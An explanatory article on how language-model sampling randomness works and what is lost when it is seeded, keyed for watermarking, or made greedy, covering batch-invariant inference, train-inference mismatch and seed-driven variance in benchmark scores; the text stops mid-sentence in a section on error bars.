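# What is lost when a language model's sampling randomness is seeded or derandomized

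## How a model draws its words and what a seed fixes

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A much simpler program, the sampler, then uses random numbers to pick one token and appends it to the text. The cycle repeats until the sampler picks a special end marker. Because the picks are random, a chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives two different answers.

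People who run models sometimes replace those random numbers. A researcher who needs to repeat an evaluation can fix them with a seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator and determines all its output. A company that wants to recognise its own model's text can compute them from a secret key, which is how several text watermarks work. An operator can also use no random numbers and always pick the most likely token. Each replacement loses something, and the loss is easy to misjudge. For example, one response made from a seed can be a fair sample from the model, but making ten responses from that seed only produces ten copies of the same sample.

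### From scores to a token

The network's raw output is one score, or logit, per token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. The softmax function turns the logits $z_v$ into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive and the division makes them sum to one, so the logits can be any real numbers. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

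The network outputs a probability distribution over tokens, and choosing one token from it is a separate step. Aboulalaâ splits this step into two stages, first reshaping the distribution and then drawing from it. The most common way to reshape it is temperature, which divides each logit by a number $T$ before the softmax. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling.

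Suppose, here and in what follows, that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, each a single token, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At $T=1$ these probabilities are unchanged. At $T=0.5$ they become roughly 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and at $T=2$ they flatten to roughly 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of A approaches 1.

Operators usually cut off the tail of the distribution as well, because errors accumulate over a long text. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token response will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, often 0.9 to 0.95. A "faithful sample" normally means a sample from the distribution after temperature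 and truncation.

Greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, takes the most probable token at each step instead of drawing one at random. When a response is longer than one token, the result may not be the most probable response, although it is often described as "the model's best answer". Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.5 or B with probability 0.3. Ten equally likely continuations follow A, while B has one continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with A and produces a text with probability 0.05, but B followed by its likely continuation has probability 0.27.

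Every other method needs a way to turn random numbers into a token, and two are standard. Inverse transform sampling lays the probabilities end to end along a segment of length 1 and throws a dart at it. Formally, number the tokens $v_1,\dots,v_m$, let $F_j=p(v_1)+\dots+p(v_j)$, draw $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and take

$$X=v_J,\qquad J=\min\{j: U\le F_j\}.$$

The model draws token $v_j$ exactly when $U$ falls between $F_{j-1}$ and $F_j$. This interval has length $p(v_j)$, so the token has probability $p(v_j)$. In the example, the model draws A if $U$ is at most 0.5, B if $U$ is above 0.5 and at most 0.8, and C if $U$ is higher.

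Gumbel-max sampling uses one random number per token instead of one in all. It adds noise to every score and takes the largest sum:

$$X=\arg\max_v\left(\frac{z_v}{T}+G_v\right),\qquad G_v=-\log(-\log U_v),$$

where the $U_v$ are independent uniform numbers and each $G_v$ consequently follows the standard Gumbel distribution, $\Pr(G\le x)=\exp(-e^{-x})$. Suppose the uniform numbers for A, B and C are 0.30, 0.80 and 0.55. The noise values are then about −0.19, 1.50 and 0.51. Adding them to the logarithms of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives −0.88, 0.30 and −1.10, and B wins, although A was the likelier token.

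It isn't obvious that this procedure respects the probabilities, but it does so exactly, as *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) sets out. Write $s_v=z_v/T$ and $S=\sum_u e^{s_u}$. For token $v$ to win with a sum of $x$, its own noisy score must land at $x$ and all the others must fall below. Multiplying those chances and adding up over every possible $x$ gives

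$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{s_v}e^{-x}\exp(-Se^{-x})\,dx=\frac{e^{s_v}}{S},$$

which is the softmax probability at temperature $T$.

Gumbel-max needs no sorting or running totals, so it suits graphics processors. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software uses it, including the popular open-source engine vLLM. For a single draw from a fixed distribution, both methods give each token the same chance of being chosen, but they can behave differently when the noise stays fixed and the probabilities change slightly. Under inverse transform sampling, $U=0.51$ gives B. If a slightly different model assigns A, B and C probabilities of 0.52, 0.32 and 0.16, the same $U$ gives A, because A's interval now extends past 0.51, even though B's probability grew by the largest factor. This cannot happen under Gumbel-max, where a winning token keeps winning if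 its probability grows by a larger factor than any other token's. This property is useful for running two models on the same random numbers.

A whole response is generated by repeating this step with new noise at every position. If the random numbers at different positions are independent, then by the chain rule of probability the full text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over texts. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) writes ancestral sampling, the ordinary left-to-right kind, as a deterministic map from an array of Gumbel noise to a sequence of tokens. All the randomness in a response comes from that array, so the source of the noise can be replaced without changing the network.

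### Seeds and keys

Computers normally produce the array with a pseudorandom generator rather than by physical chance. *PRNG*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, defines such a generator as a deterministic process that takes one or more seeds and outputs values that appear random under specified statistical tests. PyTorch, the machine-learning library that much of this software uses, historically used Mersenne Twister on ordinary processors and Philox on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sampling from a language model is therefore normally pseudorandom even when nobody fixes the seed.

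Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with a board game whose players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen place, instead of rolling a die. The game plays just as it would with dice. To extend the analogy, if the players started a second game from the same place in pi, they would get the same rolls in the same order.

With a fresh, secret seed and a sound generator, replacing true randomness with pseudorandom numbers changes nothing about a model's text that anyone can feasibly detect. NIST's *Pseudorandom* requires output that is "computationally indistinguishable from random" as long as the internal workings stay hidden, meaning that no efficient program can tell the two apart with more than a negligible advantage. If pseudorandom numbers made a model's answers less varied or less accurate by an amount that an efficient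 program could measure, running the model and that program together would be an efficient test for telling the generator from true randomness. A sound generator, by definition, admits no such test.

Both conditions matter. On soundness, Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) show in *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI* that the generators most widely deployed in AI, Philox and its relative Threefry, are open to practical attacks that need few resources. This is serious where someone gains by predicting the numbers, but it seems very unlikely to affect a count of distinct answers or a benchmark score, because nobody designed those measurements to exploit the weakness. The same team found that a cryptographically secure replacement has a negligible effect on the overall workload. The seed also has to come from a large enough pool. A program that picks its seed from 0 to 99 can produce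 at most a hundred responses to a given prompt, however many the model could write, and anyone can list them.

A generator produces a stream that has to be read in order. A keyed pseudorandom function does a related job without the order: give it a secret key and any input, and it returns a random-looking value that belongs to that input. Mantri and Wang (2026), in *Watermarking for Generative Models*, their notes on an MIT lecture, state the definition as a family of functions $F_k$, one for each key $k$, such that for every efficient algorithm $\mathcal{A}$,

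$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}^{F_k}\to 1]-\Pr[\mathcal{A}^{R}\to 1]\le 2^{-\lambda}.$$

Here $R$ is a truly random function, the superscript means that $\mathcal{A}$ can query the function freely, and $\lambda$ sets the level of security. The key must be at least $\lambda$ bits long, since otherwise an attacker could exceed the bound by guessing the key.

Software engineers use the same construction without secrecy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving engine SGLang generates Gumbel noise with a seeded hash function, so that the same input and seed always yield the same token, even at temperatures above zero.

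### Four regimes

In practice, there are four choices. The first is to give every response fresh randomness, using a seed or a stretch of a long random stream that no other response has used. Most people picture this when they think of sampling.

In the second, every response starts from one fixed seed. Software documentation uses "seed" for both a global seed and a per-request seed, and only a per-request seed that stays the same across requests has this effect. A global seed starts the stream of random numbers once, when the program starts. Later requests read further along the stream, so ten requests in one run get ten different stretches of numbers, which repeat only when someone restarts the program and runs the same job again. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, that engine's global seed defaults to 0, and a user cannot leave it unset. A per-request seed restarts the stream for each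 request. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's deterministic mode uses a per-request seed that defaults to 42, so a user who wants several different answers to one prompt has to supply several different seeds.

The third regime, keyed sampling, feeds a secret key and, usually, the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function and uses the result as the sampler's noise. Aaronson described the idea in 2022, while working at OpenAI, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. Its main use is still watermarking, in which anyone who holds the key can later check whether a text fits the noise. Two prompts that end in different words get unrelated noise under keyed sampling but the same noise under a per-request seed. If that shared noise happens to favour the token "yes", it makes "yes" more likely as the first word of every yes-or-no answer in the batch.

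A key can repeat within a single response. If the same few tokens occur twice, they produce the same random numbers both times. This key collision breaks the independence between positions that made the full text an exact draw from the model's distribution. A seeded stream avoids this problem within one response because it moves on to new numbers at each position.

Greedy decoding is the fourth. It uses no random numbers, and so has nothing to seed or to key.

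### One answer and many answers

Back to A, B and C. With fresh randomness, two answers agree if both are A, both B or both C, which has probability $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=0.38$. In ten answers, the expected number of distinct ones is three minus the chances that each answer fails to appear:

$$3-0.5^{10}-0.7^{10}-0.8^{10}\approx 2.86.$$

With one fixed seed, a model gives the same answer every time it is run on the same prompt. Greedy decoding also repeats its answer, as does keyed sampling, at least in its plain form, when the prompt and key are the same.

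| Regime | A single answer | Chance that two answers agree | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | A, B or C at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 2.86 on average |
| One fixed seed per request | A, B or C at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 over the choice of seed | 1 | 1 |
| Keyed sampling, same prompt and key | A, B or C at 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 over the choice of key | 1 | 1 |
| Greedy decoding | A | 1 | 1 |

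A fixed seed and greedy decoding differ in the first column, though they look the same in the last two and people treat them as interchangeable ways of "turning the randomness off". Greedy decoding gives everyone A every time, while a fixed seed repeats one fair draw, which is B or C for half of all seeds. Someone who runs the example once with seed 42 and gets C learns that C is an answer the model gives, which greedy decoding would never have shown.

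Two kinds of distribution are at work here. The single-response distribution is how likely each response is when one response comes out and the seed or key is itself random. Seeding preserves it. The joint distribution is how likely each combination is when several responses come out. For two answers $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, fresh randomness gives

$$\Pr(Y_1=a,\,Y_2=b)=p(a)\,p(b),$$

whereas two answers from the same seed have probability $p(a)$ of both being $a$ and no chance at all of differing. Add up either joint distribution over $Y_2$ and the same 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 come back for $Y_1$. No test that looks at one response per seed can see the difference, and anyone who asks twice has a good chance of seeing it. Ten identical answers in a row would turn up about once in a thousand tries under fresh randomness.

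A seeded sampler preserves the model's probabilities only on average over seeds. Once a particular seed is fixed, the answer is certain. Lecture slides from UCSD describe the same effect with a key, which leaves the distribution of the next token unchanged for anyone without it but makes the sequence deterministic for anyone who has it. Watermarking researchers call a watermark "distortion-free" if it preserves the model's probabilities, but the term can mean several things. A tutorial from the Lei Li Lab distinguishes guarantees that cover one token, one whole sequence or many sequences, and guarantees that hold for every key or only on average over keys. The simplest scheme in Mantri and Wang's notes uses a fixed list of random numbers as its key. Each token keeps its proper probability, but they point out that this is a weaker property than undetectability, which must hold even if an adversary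 can query the model repeatedly.

How much an evaluator can learn from ten responses depends on their joint distribution. Suppose the evaluator estimates how often the model answers A. Ten fresh draws give an estimate that centres on 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Ten draws from one seed are identical, so they give an estimate of either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as a single draw. Both methods are right on average over seeds. Greedy decoding gives an estimate of 1 however many times the evaluator repeats it. Now suppose that C is a harmful answer. Ten fresh draws expose it at least once with probability 0.89, ten same-seed draws expose it with probability 0.2, and greedy decoding never exposes it.

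The loss comes from reusing a seed, so an evaluator can avoid it and still get repeatable results by recording a list of different seeds. A list of ten is as repeatable as a single seed, and its ten answers behave like ten freshly sampled ones, provided nobody picked the seeds for their results.

A seed can also do damage if it leaks or if someone picks it to get a particular answer. Anyone who knows the seed, the prompt and the model can compute the response before it appears, which helps an auditor but exposes any response meant to be secret. Someone who picks the seed can try different ones until the model gives the answer they want. A fifth of all seeds give C, so finding one takes about five tries on average. The result is perfectly reproducible but doesn't show how often C occurs.

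Sometimes the goal is to change the joint distribution. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) run several models on the same random numbers so that no model gets luckier noise than another. This method, called coupled generation, preserves each model's own distribution of responses and changes only which responses occur together across models.

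All of these calculations assume that the probabilities are the same on every run. On real servers, small numerical errors change the logits enough that even greedy decoding does not reliably return the same text twice, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out.

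## The Thinking Machines experiment on repeating an output exactly

A seed fixes the random numbers but leaves the logits free to change. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write a served response as a function of everything that can affect it. With the model, software and hardware held fixed, this comes down to

$$y=F(x,s,b),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the seed and $b$ the batch, meaning the other requests that the server is processing at the same moment and the way it has arranged them. In exact arithmetic $b$ would drop out, because a language model's equations treat each request separately. On an ordinary server it doesn't drop out. Fixing $s$ is therefore not enough to repeat an output, and neither is greedy decoding. Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the problem to its source in September 2025 and showed how to remove it.

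### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers store most fractions in floating point, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. With three digits, adding 23.4 to 1230 gives 1250 instead of 1253.4. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions affects the total:

$$(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}=0,\qquad 0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})=0.1.$$

A short program in the lab's post adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

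Neural networks consist largely of long sums, so adding the numbers in a different order can change the logits. A graphics processor (GPU) runs thousands of threads at once, and some GPU programs add numbers in whatever order the threads finish, but the calculation that turns a text into logits normally uses none of these programs. The Thinking Machines post therefore disagrees with a common explanation, that the order changes because threads finish at different times, and quotes a version of it from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025). When the lab multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit every time. If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return exactly the same answers.

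In practice the set of requests is never the same. A server saves time by processing many users' requests as one batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Kernels, the small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. With a large batch, each of the GPU's cores can compute a whole sum. With a single request, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and then combines the partial totals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, and therefore the rounding.

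The lab demonstrated this with one matrix multiplication. It computed the first row of the product alone and then again with 2,047 other rows, and the two versions of that row differed by as much as 1,669. The example exaggerates the effect because it adds products of up to about a million that mostly cancel. In a language model, the discrepancy is normally tiny. One user's request can change the last digits of another user's logits, although no content passes between the requests. This can also happen on CPUs and Google's TPUs.

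Tiny differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore picked a different word. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because Gumbel-max sampling picks the token with the largest sum of score and noise, and rounding can change which token that is when the two largest sums are close. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, and the rest of the two responses can have little in common.

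### A thousand greedy answers

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The lab got 80 different texts, although one would expect greedy decoding to produce the same text every time. The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time.

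All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's birth date of May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, where the answers began to give his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The answers diverged further at later tokens in the same way, which produced the other distinct texts.

An evaluator can't use the variety that greedy decoding produces on a busy server as a substitute for real sampling. Rounding can change the choice only when two continuations have similar probabilities. Sampling at temperature 1 would therefore have produced each of them often, but here one appeared in fewer than 1% of answers. An answer much less likely than the top one, like C with its probability of 0.2 in the earlier example, would never appear under greedy decoding. The frequencies reflect how busy the server was and how its kernels round, and they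 would be different on another day.

When the lab replaced the standard kernels with ones that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

### Fixing the order of addition

The replacement kernels are batch-invariant, meaning that a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Kernels that handle each number separately already have this property, so the lab had to change only normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, which add many numbers together.

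Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, so that the numbers keep a standard size as they pass through the network. The usual variant, RMSNorm, computes

$$x_i \mapsto \frac{w_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}},$$

where the $w_i$ are learned weights, and the sum in the denominator is the part that depends on order. The lab's fix is to give each token's list to a single core whatever the batch size. When the batch is small, some cores stay idle, which the lab accepts because small batches finish quickly anyway.

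A GPU multiplies matrices by computing rectangular tiles of the output. A small batch has too few tiles to occupy every core, so ordinary kernels split the sums inside a tile or switch to a different hardware instruction, and either can change the order of addition. The lab compiled one configuration and used it for every batch size, which was about 20% slower than cuBLAS, Nvidia's library.

Attention was the hardest operation to make repeatable. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, whose intermediate results the server keeps in a cache, so the order of addition can depend on how the server divides up the request as well as on the batch size. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 48 new tokens arrive when 80 are already in the cache. Handling the old and new tokens separately takes five blocks, three for the old and two for the new, while handling all 128 together takes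 four. The lab solved this by writing the new tokens into the cache before attention starts, so that the layout is always the same.

Another difficulty arises when the model is generating text. It processes one token of each request at a time, and a long text leaves one very long sum to divide among the cores. Ordinary kernels choose the number of pieces to keep the cores busy. They might split 1,000 cached tokens into four pieces of 250, but use a different number when the server is busier. The lab instead fixed the size of each piece. With a size of 256, those 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, regardless of the server's load.

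### The cost in speed

The lab measured how much determinism slowed generation by having a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generate 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard version of vLLM took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55, which an improved attention kernel reduced to 42. Later the same month, LMSYS built the kernels into SGLang and reported an average slowdown of 34%. LMSYS also found that ordinary SGLang gave as many as 18 different outputs for one prompt in 50 trials, while the deterministic mode always gave one.

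In 2026, Xin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of both engines on larger systems, using a 30-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model, each spread over four GPUs, and found much larger delays. Their highest figures come from overloaded servers whose queues kept growing, so they reflect running near capacity more than ordinary use. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how determinism can also slow other users' requests. When a single request that needs determinism joins a batch, every request in the batch has to use the slower kernels, and throughput drops by 56%.

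Engineers have since looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates tokens at full speed, then checks them with a fixed order of addition and rolls back any that fail. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a constant shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the batch shape and leaves the kernels unchanged. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the batch affects the result only because the engine uses the batch size to choose among them. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice.

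| Method | What the researchers measured | Time relative to the ordinary engine |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, first version | Total time, 8B model, one GPU | 2.1× |
| Thinking Machines Lab, improved attention | Total time, 8B model, one GPU | 1.6× |
| SGLang's mode, measured by LMSYS | Total time, 8B model, one GPU | 1.34× on average |
| SGLang's mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | Time per token, 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.59–6.34× |
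| vLLM's mode, measured by Xin and colleagues | Time per token, 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 2.83–10.3× |
| Fixed batch shape, from *BlockLock* | Latency, 8B and 14B models, batches of four | 1.05–1.07× |
| Detent, from Xin and colleagues | Time per token, 30B and 70B models, four GPUs | 1.04–1.17× |

The rows measure different things on different machines, so they don't rank the methods precisely. Still, most of the slowdown appears to come from unoptimised software, and repeatability itself may add little. Detent's figure is low partly because it tunes itself to the expected traffic, and it becomes slower when the traffic changes.

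An engine's deterministic mode also doesn't guarantee determinism for every model. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared complete sets of logits bit by bit while varying the batch, how the engine split the prompt, and its use of the cache. vLLM's mode matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all the deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang they tried produced mismatches with Gemma 3 4B. One of the vLLM configurations matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches, while the ordinary engine matched in 70. vLLM's documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, still labels the feature as beta and doesn't list Gemma 3 among the tested models. Anyone who relies on such a mode should therefore test it on the model they use. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with machine-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 of their comparisons.

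### Repeatable computation with different seeds

Batch invariance removes $b$ from $F(x,s,b)$, so the output still depends on the seed $s$. This is quite different from fixing one seed or decoding greedily, although people call all three "deterministic". A batch-invariant server is slower, but its outputs remain as varied as before because each request can still have its own seed.

Xin and colleagues tested the combination. They generated 512 solutions to maths problems at temperature 1, recording the seeds, and then generated them again with other requests in the batch. All 512 matched the originals bit for bit. Throughput was 84% to 92% of the ordinary engine's. In a separate greedy test on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school maths problems, Detent and SGLang's deterministic mode scored within about half a point of each other and of the ordinary engine, so fixing the order of addition didn't noticeably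 reduce accuracy.

The sampler has to be batch-invariant too. In SGLang's deterministic mode, the team found that seeded outputs changed in all 20 test cases where one other request in the batch used greedy decoding or top-p, but stayed the same when every request used plain temperature sampling. An evaluator who shares a server with other users could miss this problem in a test where all the requests have the same settings.

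### Agreement between sampler and trainer

Reinforcement learning needs both repeatable computation and varied responses. During training, a model writes responses, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Popular methods such as GRPO compare several responses to the same prompt. If those responses all came from the same seed, they would be identical and get the same score, so comparing them would give the trainer no basis for adjusting the model.

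A fast engine such as vLLM usually writes the responses, while separate software does the training. Both hold the same weights, but they add in different orders and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The standard on-policy method assumes that the responses come from the very distribution that the trainer is adjusting. When the two disagree, the training is slightly off-policy, meaning that the model learns from text that a slightly different model wrote. The size of the disagreement can be expressed as a KL divergence,

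$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{sampler}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y)}\right],$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems in three ways. In the first run, which didn't correct for the mismatch between sampler and trainer, the reward collapsed partway through, at about the same time as the divergence spiked. The second run used importance weighting, which multiplies each response's contribution by $\pi_{\text{trainer}}(y)/\pi_{\text{sampler}}(y)$. The divergence stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. In the third run, the lab made the sampler and trainer agree bit for bit. The divergence was exactly zero, and training went smoothly without any correction.

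Exact agreement kept training stable, but so did a standard statistical correction. Xin and colleagues later got a similar result with a recipe already known to collapse. With the ordinary engine, the average reward fell from 0.73 at step 299 to 0.44 at step 500, and the score on a maths competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With exact agreement, the reward rose to 0.84 and the run remained stable through step 600, though each token took 1.18 times as long. These results show that rounding differences can ruin a training run, but not how often this happens, because researchers tend to choose unstable recipes for these experiments.

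In practice, exact agreement may be most useful for finding bugs, because if the divergence should be zero, any other value points to a fault. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a bitwise-consistent training run with the PyTorch library TorchTitan. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) extends the approach to another training system and gives the difficulty of debugging as a reason. LMSYS and the developers of slime, a training framework, also made whole training runs repeatable, and two independent runs produced identical curves.

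### Numerical precision and benchmark scores

Yuan and colleagues measured how much hardware and batch size can change a model's evaluation score. They ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. They used BF16, the usual 16-bit number format, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, even though the model, questions and decoding rule stayed the same.

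AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the model's reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, any of which might be a near-tie. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Xin and colleagues' results on GSM8K fit this pattern. When they changed only the load on an ordinary SGLang server, the text of the 30-billion-parameter model's greedy solution changed on 790 of the 1,319 problems and its final answer on 33. Some answers became right while others became wrong, so accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Accuracy on a large benchmark can therefore stay nearly constant even when many individual answers are unstable. This instability matters more when studying one particular answer than when comparing averages.

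One remedy is to calculate with more digits. With the 32-bit format FP32, the spread on AIME fell to zero for this model, and only 2.2% of its MATH500 responses diverged between set-ups, compared with more than 90% with BF16. FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits as needed. It uses 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of responses diverge.

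The higher precision of FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, whatever the order of addition. Batch-invariant kernels instead fix the order, but normally only for one hardware set-up, so they would not remove all the variation that Yuan and colleagues found when they also changed the GPUs. Matching outputs across different numbers of GPUs requires additional kernels.

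Averaging several sampled runs also gives a stable score, even if the individual texts can't be repeated. At temperature 0.7 with BF16, the DeepSeek model's average AIME score had a standard deviation across set-ups of 1.7 points when the team averaged 16 runs and 0.4 points when it averaged 64. With 64 runs, FP32 had the larger spread, 0.7 points, which the team attributes to the small number of problems. The team recommends averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars, and using FP32 if an evaluator can do only one greedy run. This numerical noise is separate from the variation in scores between seeds.

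### What providers offer

Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose the kernels, precision and seeds. Customers of commercial providers have far less control, and their control has been shrinking.

OpenAI introduced a seed parameter in November 2023, promising "(mostly) consistent outputs" (*How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*, 2023), and has since deprecated it. According to OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, the system makes a "best effort" to repeat an output but does not guarantee it. Each response can carry a fingerprint that identifies the configuration of OpenAI's servers, so customers can tell when the configuration has changed. The fingerprint doesn't identify the batch, so the answer can differ even when the fingerprint is the same. Microsoft, which also serves OpenAI's models, warns that longer responses are generally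 less repeatable even with a seed, as one would expect if every extra token is another chance of a near-tie.

Google describes its seed similarly. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* says that the model makes a best effort to repeat its response when the seed is fixed, that the seed is random by default, and that responses at temperature 0 are "mostly deterministic". Some of Google's newer models don't offer greedy decoding. Citing Google's migration guide, Schmalbach reports in a blog post that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore any temperature, top-p or top-k setting in a request. A customer who requests temperature 0 gets no error and might reasonably believe that the setting took effect.

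Anthropic's interface is stricter. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list temperature, top-p and top-k as the sampling parameters, but not a seed, and state that any of the three can cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026. Anthropic rejects non-default values on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. An evaluator can still send these models the same prompt many times and count the different answers, but can retrieve a particular answer only if they saved it.

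## Benchmark comparisons with one seed, many seeds and shared seeds

An evaluator who fixes the seed and uses a batch-invariant server gets the same benchmark score every time, but another seed might give a very different score.

Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions and a model answers each of them correctly half the time. If the answers are independent, the score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091,$$

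or about 9 percentage points. More than a third of seeds give a score of 40% or less, or of 60% or more. Someone who reruns seed 42 five times gets five identical scores and sees none of this. If two people test the same model with one seed each, their scores differ by ten points or more about half the time. An evaluator who tries ten seeds and publishes the best result can expect to report about 64%.

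Nine points is the worst case for 30 questions. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, the variance of its score on $N$ fixed questions is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i).$$

A model that always gets the same 15 questions right and the other 15 wrong also scores 50%, but it does so with every seed. Results on real benchmarks fall between these two cases, so researchers have to measure how much scores vary across seeds.

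### How much scores vary between seeds

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models on three maths benchmarks with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions. Independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the top of that range may be the gap between seeds instead. In the main results, which use ten seeds, the largest deviation on AIME 2024 is 8.9 points. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the deviation was 4.8 points on AIME 2024 and 0.3 on the much larger MATH500.

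Differences of this size matter because researchers often claim improvements of a few points. The Open-RS team, one of several groups that trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill further with reinforcement learning, had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three Open-RS models with ten seeds, the models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, against 28.7% for the original model. Of the reinforcement-learning variants they tested, only DeepScaleR, at 37.0%, was significantly better than the original across benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for small benchmarks.

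Later measurements also show that variation between runs depends heavily on the number of questions. In *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-centred model family, each model ran three times per benchmark with only the seed changed, and almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable benchmark had 100 questions and an average standard deviation of 3.1 points. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports variation across eight runs of below 5 points on AIME, under 2 on the science benchmark GPQA, and less than 0.5 on all the others. Averaging many answers per question reduces the variation even on a tiny benchmark. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), each AIME score is an average over 32 answers per question, and the deviation between seeds falls to between 0.7 and 1.2 points.

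Agents, which take many steps and use software tools, can be much less stable. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one agent on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the agent succeeded or failed on each task independently, with the same average success rate, the standard deviation would be at most 4.7 points, so the agent's own randomness probably doesn't explain all of the variation. The AI judge that scored the tasks was also random and wrote new marking criteria for each run.

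Variation like this can reverse a comparison. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration in *ReasonBENCH* 30 times. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the best prompting strategy beat its nearest competitor in 77% of head-to-head runs. A researcher who ran each strategy once would have had almost a one-in-four chance of not seeing the better one win.

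### Error bars

A score can also vary because the benchmark's authors could have chosen other questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this "data noise" from the "prediction noise" of sampling different answers to the same question. For a single run, the two variances add up to the total:

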